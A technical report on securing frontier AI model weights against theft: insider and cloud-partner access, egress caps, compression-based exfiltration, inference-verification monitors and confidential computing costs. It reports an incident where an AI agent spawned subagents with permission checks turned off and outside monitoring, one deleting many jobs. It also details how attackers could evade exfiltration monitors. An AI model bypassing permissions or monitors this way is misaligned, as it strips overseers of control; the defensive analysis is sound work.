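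The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. The redaction is understandable, because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether two-party control covers every route to the weights or leaves a major gap.

OpenAI described something similar in a June 2024 post about the security of its research infrastructure. Access to storage containing weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company promised further control over access to weights, which suggests that it no longer considered its arrangements sufficient. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly set targets. They recommend RAND Security Levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities,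 which specify how strong the protection should be but not who can open the files. Both companies' accounts are also self-reported.

### Employees and agents with legitimate access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the protections its models should have, divided insiders into two groups in May 2025. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process weights and can't request it. "Sophisticated" insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The names are misleading because they refer to access rather than skill, so even a junior engineer with permanent access counts as sophisticated.

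The ASL-3 standard covers only basic insiders. Until May 14, 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic narrowed the standard that day, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision. Critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was out of compliance before the change.

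The critics' better objection was that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard is supposed to stop organised criminals, so it has to deal with what they could do from the account of someone who works on the weights. Anthropic's controls partly address this, because a hijacker lacks the employee's security key and approved laptop, while a dishonest employee has both, knows the procedures and can give a believable reason for a request. The controls can stop the hijacker without stopping the employee, but only if no exception lets one account reach the weights alone.

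Although the standard excludes these insiders, Anthropic still applies two-party control to the people who can request access. When it announced ASL-3, it also named better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work. The standard still excluded them in August 2026, when, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's position was that no frontier developer could yet stop them or the most capable states.

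AI agents also make access harder to restrict, because they often work with the permissions of the employee who started them. In a case from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. People noticed when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

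If one of those agents had copied files instead, no jobs would have gone missing to alert anyone. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very probably have blocked the bypass, but its monitoring of agents still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. An agent should have its own identity, so that the company can limit its permissions and tell its actions apart from the employee's. It also shouldn't be able to give the agents it starts more permissions than it has.

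### Can employees of a cloud company reach Claude's weights?

Anthropic serves Claude from machines it administers and also through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, so employees of three other companies maintain hardware that runs the model. Anthropic says that such partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for model deployments.

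Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that this wasn't enough. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), makes the following argument:

1. Anthropic's standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary datacentres.
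3. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's own team could have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. The team could alter access logs, or arrange for a new copy of Claude to start on a machine of its choice.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He criticized Anthropic for promising protection it probably couldn't provide, but he didn't call its choice especially reckless.

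Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment and has made no exceptions for clouds. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka later reported that Clinton had also pointed him to the May 14 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point about the change and doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. He read "insider" as including people outside Anthropic with authorised access. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees. He estimated that the wider meaning covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies were authorised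 to access the weights.

The two men were partly counting different people as sophisticated insiders. The policy defined these insiders by their access to *systems that process* weights, which could include many datacentre staff. Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he later said he didn't know why the policy used the broader wording. Under his reading, the standard requires Anthropic to be well protected against a cloud employee who can touch the machine but has no authorisation. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was, but added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

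That leaves a technical disagreement about what someone with physical access could do. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that its staff cannot log in and read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that there is a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the extra protection datacentres would need.

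Removing logins is a strong defence against an administrator at a keyboard, and a technician can't read a running server just by standing next to it. But the weights are readable in host memory and on PCIe, so a team that can attach equipment to the server could try to read them there. The claim that it could do so "without much difficulty" is harder to justify, because the team would need specialised skills and would have to work without colleagues or Anthropic noticing.

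The argument about whether Anthropic broke its promise concerns an old version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, and it now describes strong protection against most attackers as an aim. The February report still lists corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 should stop, and it still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems. This leaves it unclear whether cloud staff count as insiders, which Anthropic could clarify.

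To show whether the weights are safe, which a definition wouldn't do, Anthropic and its partners could publish how many cloud employees can log in to or physically open a host that holds Claude, and how many can do so alone. They could also say whether Anthropic verifies a machine's hardware identity before sending it weights, a check that would make it harder to divert a new copy to the wrong machine, and whether access logs are stored where the cloud company can't alter them.

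The best evidence would come from a test in which independent specialists act as a corrupt executive's team, with a manager's authority and physical access to a running host in an ordinary datacentre. The host would hold dummy weights in place of Claude's. If the team extracted them unnoticed, Habryka would be right about the danger. Failure would be weaker evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a better team might still succeed.

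## Can limits on outbound traffic keep the weights from leaving?

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out of the datacentre. Over a network, the time this takes is

transfer time = size ÷ rate.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. A thief needs 80 seconds to send out one terabyte at 100 gigabits per second, about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. With a low enough cap, a theft that would have finished before anyone reacted takes weeks, so the security team has a chance to notice it.

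Limiting outbound traffic suits AI companies because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. An answer of 500 tokens is about 2 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights takes as much traffic as 500 million answers. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested that a company might be able to set the cap low enough to stop even an attacker in full control of its inference servers from getting the weights out, without customers noticing. A cap is also simple to enforce, because the device enforcing it only has to count bytes, regardless of how the attacker got in.

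### The answers add up

A popular service sends a lot of answers. Suppose it produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 4 MB per second, and at that rate one terabyte takes

1,000,000 MB ÷ 4 MB per second = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

The company can't set the cap any lower without turning customers away, and it probably has to set it higher because traffic has peaks. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, the cap has to be 12 MB per second, and a thief who could use all of it would finish in less than a day. A daily quota would slow the thief down. The service sends about 346 GB on an average day, so a quota of 400 GB would leave room for the busy hour, but the theft would take two and a half days.

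An attacker couldn't fill the whole allowance with stolen data, because customers would stop getting answers and complain within minutes, so the attacker has to let most of the real traffic through. If stolen data made up a tenth of the 4 MB per second, the theft would take 29 days. Greenblatt similarly points out that even when the cap is too high to prevent theft by itself, the attacker still needs to control a substantial fraction of the outbound traffic.

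### Where to put the cap

Suppose the service runs on 1,000 hosts, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and sends an average of 4 kilobytes per second. With a cap of 12 kilobytes per second per host, an intruder on one host would need more than two and a half years to send a terabyte of weights. But a single software flaw might give the intruder access to all 1,000 hosts. The intruder could then send a different thousandth of the weights from each and finish in less than a day.

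A cap on a cluster limits the total traffic its hosts can send out. A cap on the site's external connection also covers routes nobody thought of, such as a forgotten test server. But a shared cap lets one compromised host use capacity the others leave idle, so it is a poor substitute for limits on individual hosts. A careful operator would set limits at all three levels and enforce them on network cards, switches and gateways that an intruder on the host can't reconfigure.

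The per-user limit at the gateway in NIST's draft also restricts how much one account can collect, but an attacker can open many accounts.

Some legitimate traffic doesn't fit under a cap sized for answers, and needs a route of its own.

| Traffic | Why it doesn't fit | A possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A full record of prompts and answers is larger than the answers alone | To a log store on the same site, with its own quota |
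| Crash dumps | One dump can be as large as the engine's memory and may contain weights | None; engineers examine dumps inside the protected environment |
| Software updates | They are large, but they travel inwards | An inbound route that lets out only short confirmations |
| Copies of a model for another site | A terabyte or more has to leave at once | A fast link to one fixed destination, for encrypted files that two people have approved |

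The route for copying models is the most dangerous of these because its purpose is to carry weights. The decryption key should travel separately, so that someone who diverts the files can't read them.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, to restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. Most of the other measures it described follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but it called these controls more unusual and experimental.

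To build the controls, Anthropic had to work out how data leaves its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. In 2025, it expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had significantly compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

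Anthropic's description of the controls doesn't specify the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal Claude's weights. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, has since co-written three papers on making egress limits more effective. The papers report research and don't show what Anthropic has deployed.

### Thieves can shrink the weights

The transfer time also falls if the thief has less to send. Companies already compress models, for instance by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can compress further by accepting a slow and expensive recovery afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes by compressing open models far beyond the usual limit, then unpacking them and repairing the damage with further training.

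The best result was on Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after being compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then repaired. The original scored 56.5 percent. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of the original model's training. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

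The larger Qwen2-7B lost much more accuracy. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent, and guessing would get about 25 percent. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison with the smaller model isn't quite fair. The paper's most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, has the weakest evidence, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals, and nobody tested whether the model still gave good answers.

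If a frontier model could be compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is unproven, the trillion-parameter model would take up about 144 GB, a seventh of its size at the 8 bits per parameter the company already uses. At 4 MB per second, the theft would take 10 hours instead of 2.9 days. A company setting a cap should probably plan for that possibility. But the thief would have to compress the weights somewhere, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this could be detectable if it happened on the company's machines.

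### Pictures and voices need more room than text

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to smuggle out a model like GPT-4 through ordinary answers. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The time in days is

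size after compression ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × usable share).

With the largest values they allow, and their assumed 32-fold compression, the formula gives these times:

| What an average user receives in a day | Data per user | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
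| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending out one image a day helps the attacker more than compressing the weights 32-fold. These estimates are rough and their assumptions favour the attacker, but the effect of output type is so large that it should remain large with more accurate numbers.

A company can avoid much of this problem by generating images and speech on separate machines. The language model's host then sends them only text, so the company can set a lower cap on that host's outbound traffic. This doesn't work if the language model produces the images or speech itself, because the large files then come from the host that holds its weights.

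### Companies can shrink the answers

Compression can help the defender too, because shorter answers let the company lower the cap without refusing anyone. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small language model predict each answer token by token, so that correcting its predictions took only a little information. A gateway with the same small model could then restore the full text. After training versions of the small model for ten topics, they reduced answers from a large set of real chats to about a tenth of their size in tokens.

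An uncompressed token takes about 17 bits in their calculations, so a tenth of that is 1.7 bits. The service with a million tokens a second would need only 1.7 megabits per second, and stealing the terabyte would take about 54 days instead of 2.9. A thief who had shrunk the weights to 144 GB would still need about eight days.

The host and the gateway have to calculate exactly the same predictions, which is difficult because computers often round slightly differently from one run to the next. One small mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. The company would also have to run the small model on both the host and the gateway for every answer.

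Rinberg and colleagues go much further with a version of the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, writes an answer and sends Opus, the large one, ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only Opus's replies count against the cap on outbound traffic, and they total 10 bits per answer. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone couldn't, the replies let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

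Much of the gain seems to come from Haiku checking its own work, because on the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Opus could also see the correct solution while replying, which it couldn't do with a real customer. The paper suggests that a company could reserve such extreme limits for its most capable models and have a smaller model write the text that customers see. For now, those customers would get answers much closer in quality to Haiku's than to Opus's.

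### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A cap on outbound traffic limits how much data leaves, but not what the data contains. A company can also check whether each answer is the one its model should have produced, which leaves an intruder less room to hide weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to do this.

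A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the engine picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value, the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, another machine should pick the same tokens. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted gateway records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the records at random.
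3. It runs the same model on the prompt and answer together, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores each token that the host actually sent by how likely an honest host would have been to send it.
5. The security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens.

The verification server can process a whole answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it token by token. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers contained stolen data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

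Honest hosts don't match perfectly, again because of rounding, which left the next token uncertain at about 2 percent of positions in the experiments. An intruder can exploit this uncertainty, so the researchers calculated how much information could fit into answers that would pass the check. That amount limits any attack through the text, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check cut the information an intruder could send out by more than 99.5 percent, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

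The paper gives two different rates for false positives, the honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The rate is less than 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the introduction. If tokens are independent, a 500-token answer would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one flagged token at a rate of 1 percent, and about a 5 percent chance at 0.01 percent. Even the lower rate would give the million-token service 100 false flags a second, so the company can't treat each one as an emergency.

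The threat model is strict in some respects. The attacker fully controls the serving host and has an accomplice outside who sends prompts and collects the answers. But the guarantee requires that:

- the verification server is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself;
- the log is complete, and the attacker can't change it;
- the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check;
- every outgoing message answers an incoming request;
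- nothing leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages or a stolen drive.

The paper is also inconsistent about seeds. In its threat model, outside attackers can choose them, but a later assumption requires that attackers have no influence over them. A company should follow the stricter rule and choose the seeds itself. The tests also didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. A company whose engine uses it would have to adapt the check.

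### An alarm that people can believe

The 2025 paper left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a method that adds up evidence across answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. The monitor then keeps a score, which starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

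1 + λ × (A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, based on the answers so far. If q is 10 percent and λ is at its maximum of 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean answer halves it. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch.

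Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so a high score is evidence of tampering. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. If the measurements of honest traffic still apply, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

The tests used four open models and streams of 250 answers. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed could imitate honest mismatches more closely, and detection rates varied widely. The monitor caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030.

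Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 scoring with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every honest stream. This is partly due to the rule, since 250 answers of 500 tokens each would contain about 12 false flags even if only 0.01 percent of tokens were wrongly flagged. More seriously, the rule missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, because the scoring classed those attackers' tokens as only suspicious.

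The new guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to measure honest traffic. An attacker can break that condition by choosing unusual prompts. Companies also change their software often, so the monitor would need frequent recalibration.

Still, the leaks it missed were slow. At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder who controlled the entire service, at a million tokens per second, would need more than eight years to send the full terabyte, or about 15 months to send 144 GB.

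### What gets past a cap

An attacker can smuggle out small secrets almost at once. At that undetected rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who had copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a backup service would need to smuggle out only the key that decrypts it. The company should therefore encrypt backups with keys that serving hosts never receive.

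Part of a model is worth much less than all of it, but a thief with most of the layers could try to train replacements for the rest. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found an easy way to get around the defence for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

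Slow theft is a problem only if the model is still valuable when the thief finishes. After eight years it wouldn't be, but verification that makes the 10-hour theft 200 times slower stretches it to only 83 days, and the model could still be valuable then. The delay helps the company only if somebody is looking for the theft. With a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, the company would catch the thief within those 83 days about 57 percent of the time. With the 0.1 percent chance that Brown and colleagues assume, it would do so only 8 percent of the time.

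A thief who sends the weights out through five sites that each have the same cap can finish in a fifth of the time it would take through one, so the company needs to monitor total outbound traffic across all sites. The management network needs a cap too, because a thief will use whichever exit has the loosest limit.

An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. Each of the larger data drives in a DGX B300 holds 3.84 TB, enough for three copies of the model. To guard against this, the company has to rely on drive encryption, locked server cages and searches at the door.

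If the weights get out, a hidden mark in them could show where they came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit mark in one layer of a small model and could still read it after further training. That is enough bits to record a time and a location. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

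## What does confidential computing protect, and what does it cost?

Confidential computing aims to keep a thief from reading the weights, even one who has root access to the host or controls its hypervisor, whereas egress limits slow down a thief who can already read them. The inference engine runs in a protected environment, usually a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software can't get. The weights arrive encrypted, and their key goes only to a machine that can prove, with signed reports from its hardware, that it is running an approved build in such an environment. This proof is called attestation.

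### From power-on to readable weights

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe much the same procedure. (Pattern Labs is a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular.) On a host with Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, it goes roughly like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturers give each processor and each GPU a secret key of its own. A certificate from the manufacturer lets outsiders check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
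2. When the host starts, the GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The processor creates the confidential virtual machine and takes a hash of the software it starts with.
3. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the processor and another from each GPU. These contain the hashes and show whether the protections are on. The virtual machine also generates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in the processor's report.
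4. It sends the reports to a key service. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the approved build, and it can pass the GPU reports to NVIDIA for checking.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory.
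7. It encrypts them again for the trip over PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

Measured boot can also withhold the key from an altered host, but it doesn't hide the loaded weights from a host administrator with root access. With a confidential virtual machine, that administrator would see only encrypted memory.

The key service is the right place to enforce these checks. According to NVIDIA (2025), the GPU driver accepts no work until the attestation software, or the user, sets a switch that marks the GPU as ready. A hurried engineer could therefore set the switch by hand and skip attestation, but skipping the key service would leave the weights encrypted.

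### What approval means

The comparison in step 4 shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. Someone has to read its source code and confirm that the compiled program comes from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one method for confirming this, called a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same code separately and check that they get identical files. A single compromised build machine then can't slip in code that copies the weights.

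They recommend a small, generic program that loads whatever model it receives and contains no secrets of its own, so it wouldn't need to change often. Real inference engines don't fit this advice well. vLLM changes about 20 times a day, and somebody has to approve a new hash for every version a company deploys.

The key service also needs protecting, because anyone who can change its rules can give themselves the key. Using the cloud company's key service is convenient, but an attacker who steals the AI company's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the rules and decrypt them without access to a GPU. The AI company can run the service on its own machines, but then it has to write code to check attestation reports, which is difficult to get right. Or it can run the service inside a protected environment, so that the key is never outside protected environments.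 Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 to mean, in effect, that the key service must run inside a protected environment.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an engine is loading weights. This arrangement would suit a model with a few serving groups better than a popular model whose engines restart all day.

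### Protecting the weights and protecting the users

A company can use confidential computing to hide the weights from a cloud company, users' conversations from whoever runs the service, or both. The two goals need separate arrangements. If the gateway decrypts each prompt before passing it on, the operator can read every conversation, even if the weights are safe in the protected environment. To protect users as well, their own devices have to check the attestation report and encrypt the prompt so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. Users, or an auditor they trust, also need to see the source code of the program running there, so they don't have to take the AI company's word that it doesn't store what they type.

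"Operator" can also mean different people. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes for AI labs with dedicated hosts, the infrastructure owner is shut out, but the lab still trusts its own administrators. This would at least partly address Habryka's worry about cloud companies, but not the worry about a dishonest engineer at the lab. To exclude that engineer too, the lab could run the engine in a confidential virtual machine and require several people's consent to change the list of approved builds.

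### Two ways to include an accelerator

Protected environments began as a feature of CPUs, and an accelerator is a separate device connected over PCIe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for bringing the accelerator into the protected environment.

In one design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The simplest version gives the decryption key only to the accelerator, so the host passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's GPUs are slightly less strict, because software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. This requires protected environments on both the CPU and the GPU.

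In the other design, the accelerator has no such features, so the processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the protected virtual machine can use it. This works with ordinary accelerators, but the weights cross PCIe unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight".

Much less is public about accelerators from other companies. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs in a protected environment. It is meant to protect users' data. Because Google owns both the model and the machines, the service doesn't show how an outside company could hide its weights from Google. Amazon's Trainium servers use the Nitro System, which is closer to the second design. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned an encrypted path for weights into Trainium2. AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD processors, including those in hosts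 with NVIDIA GPUs, but on its own it doesn't extend that protection to an AMD accelerator such as the MI300X.

### Where the data are readable

The table shows what happens to weights and conversations on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell B200 when confidential computing is on.

| Place | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
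| PCIe between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Readable, but the GPU blocks outside access | Readable, but the GPU blocks outside access | Probably the same |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not used | Readable | Encrypted |
| Network to other hosts | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer standard, TDISP, that would let the virtual machine and the GPU communicate directly over an encrypted PCIe connection, but both the processor and the GPU have to support it. The host's commands to the GPU are encrypted,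 but their metadata, such as the size and number of messages, is not.

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption when eight Hopper GPUs are used together, to improve performance. In August 2025, its software for the B200 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, so NVLink was irrelevant. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid could test eight B200s together with NVLink encryption on.

Published accounts disagree about whether HBM is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory but the H100 does not. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that both generations control access to the memory but leave its contents unencrypted.

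NVIDIA's documentation is more consistent with Jain and colleagues' account. The August 2025 release notes cover confidential computing on the Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation-derived server card. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory, but they don't mention such encryption for the other GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Hopper and Blackwell GPUs decrypting data on the way into their "internal protected storage". The difference makes sense, because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board, where somebody could reach the wiring, whereas the other GPUs use HBM, which is in the same package as the GPU.

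For the H100, this evidence is conclusive. For the B200, the conclusion depends partly on an omission by NVIDIA, which is weaker evidence than an explicit denial. The opposing claims are weaker still, because Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and took the security for granted, and Chrapek and colleagues had no confidential B100 to test. NVIDIA does advertise "memory-encrypted AI workloads", which is accurate for the host's memory.

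The GPU blocks the CPU and other GPUs from reading the protected part of its memory. To read that memory, an attacker would need a flaw in the GPU's hardware or firmware, or a way to probe inside the GPU package.

### What does it cost?

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without confidential computing on one host with eight B200s and Intel processors. Chrapek and colleagues rented confidential and ordinary H100s from Microsoft Azure.

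| Model and GPUs | Workload and software | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one H100 | vLLM, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4 to 7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200 | Standard SGLang | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Patched SGLang, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched SGLang, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
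| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPUs do their arithmetic as fast as before. The delays come from communication with the host and between GPUs.

Every time the host submits work to a GPU, encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, each step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the software recorded the whole step and replayed it as one submission, the slowdown almost disappeared, with each step taking 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50.

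Asad and Grunseid estimate the cost by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. This matches one of their tests with vLLM, but for the synthetic test it gives

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

whereas the measured increase was 3.7. They do call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 per submission in an eight-GPU setup.

The loss of more than a third on Qwen3-8B has another cause. Normally, the host copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next one. With confidential computing on, the copy blocks the engine's scheduler, so the GPU has to wait. Letting a separate thread do the copying fixes this. With that change and a few other patches, the loss on a single GPU fell to almost nothing in most tests, although one workload with long prompts still lost 6.5 percent. The patches were not yet standard in the engines when Asad and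 Grunseid ran their tests, so a company that turns on confidential computing without adding them may see the large loss.

Encrypting NVLink is harder to avoid. It reduced the speed of common exchanges between GPUs by about 10 percent, and small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The slowdown is greatest while the GPUs process the prompt, so a long answer spreads it over more tokens. Using fewer GPUs or expert parallelism also helps. With 256-token answers, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 under tensor parallelism rose from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For Qwen3.5-397B, which used expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism, it fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent.

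Small differences in these results don't mean much. Asad and Grunseid ran the same MiniMax workload in two separate series and measured a loss of 4.8 percent in one and 1.1 percent in the other. Two sets of five repeats then gave 3.6 and 2.8 percent, so the loss appears in the table as "about 3%".

To make up for a 3 percent loss, a company that needs 1,000 hosts would need

1,000 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1,031.

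With a loss of 35 percent it would need about 1,540, and would probably leave confidential computing off.

Engines also take longer to start. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in one test and about 10 GB per second in another. At the slower speed, loading the 125 GB share of the hypothetical model into one GPU would take about 36 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds without encryption. The delay matters little for an engine that runs for days. Engineers also lose detailed profiling of the GPU, which confidential computing disables because it could leak data.

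Neither study measured a model spread over several hosts, where the slowdown could be much larger. NVIDIA's release notes list direct transfers between a GPU and a network card as incompatible with confidential computing, so the data have to go through the host's processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 GB per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. A company that splits its largest model across hosts can't assume the slowdown will be only 3 percent.

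Larger groups of GPUs connected by NVLink would avoid some of this traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the usual speed across the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of its newest GPUs. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in its own Blackwell tests with a Qwen 3.5 model. NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both have a commercial interest in the results, so it would be useful for an independent laboratory to repeat the B200 tests.

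### A flawed engine inside a sound environment

The protected environment keeps outsiders from reading the engine's memory, but it can't stop the engine from sending the weights out. An attacker who takes over the engine is already inside that environment, as in the NEAR AI breach. NVIDIA lists application flaws among the things its design doesn't protect against.

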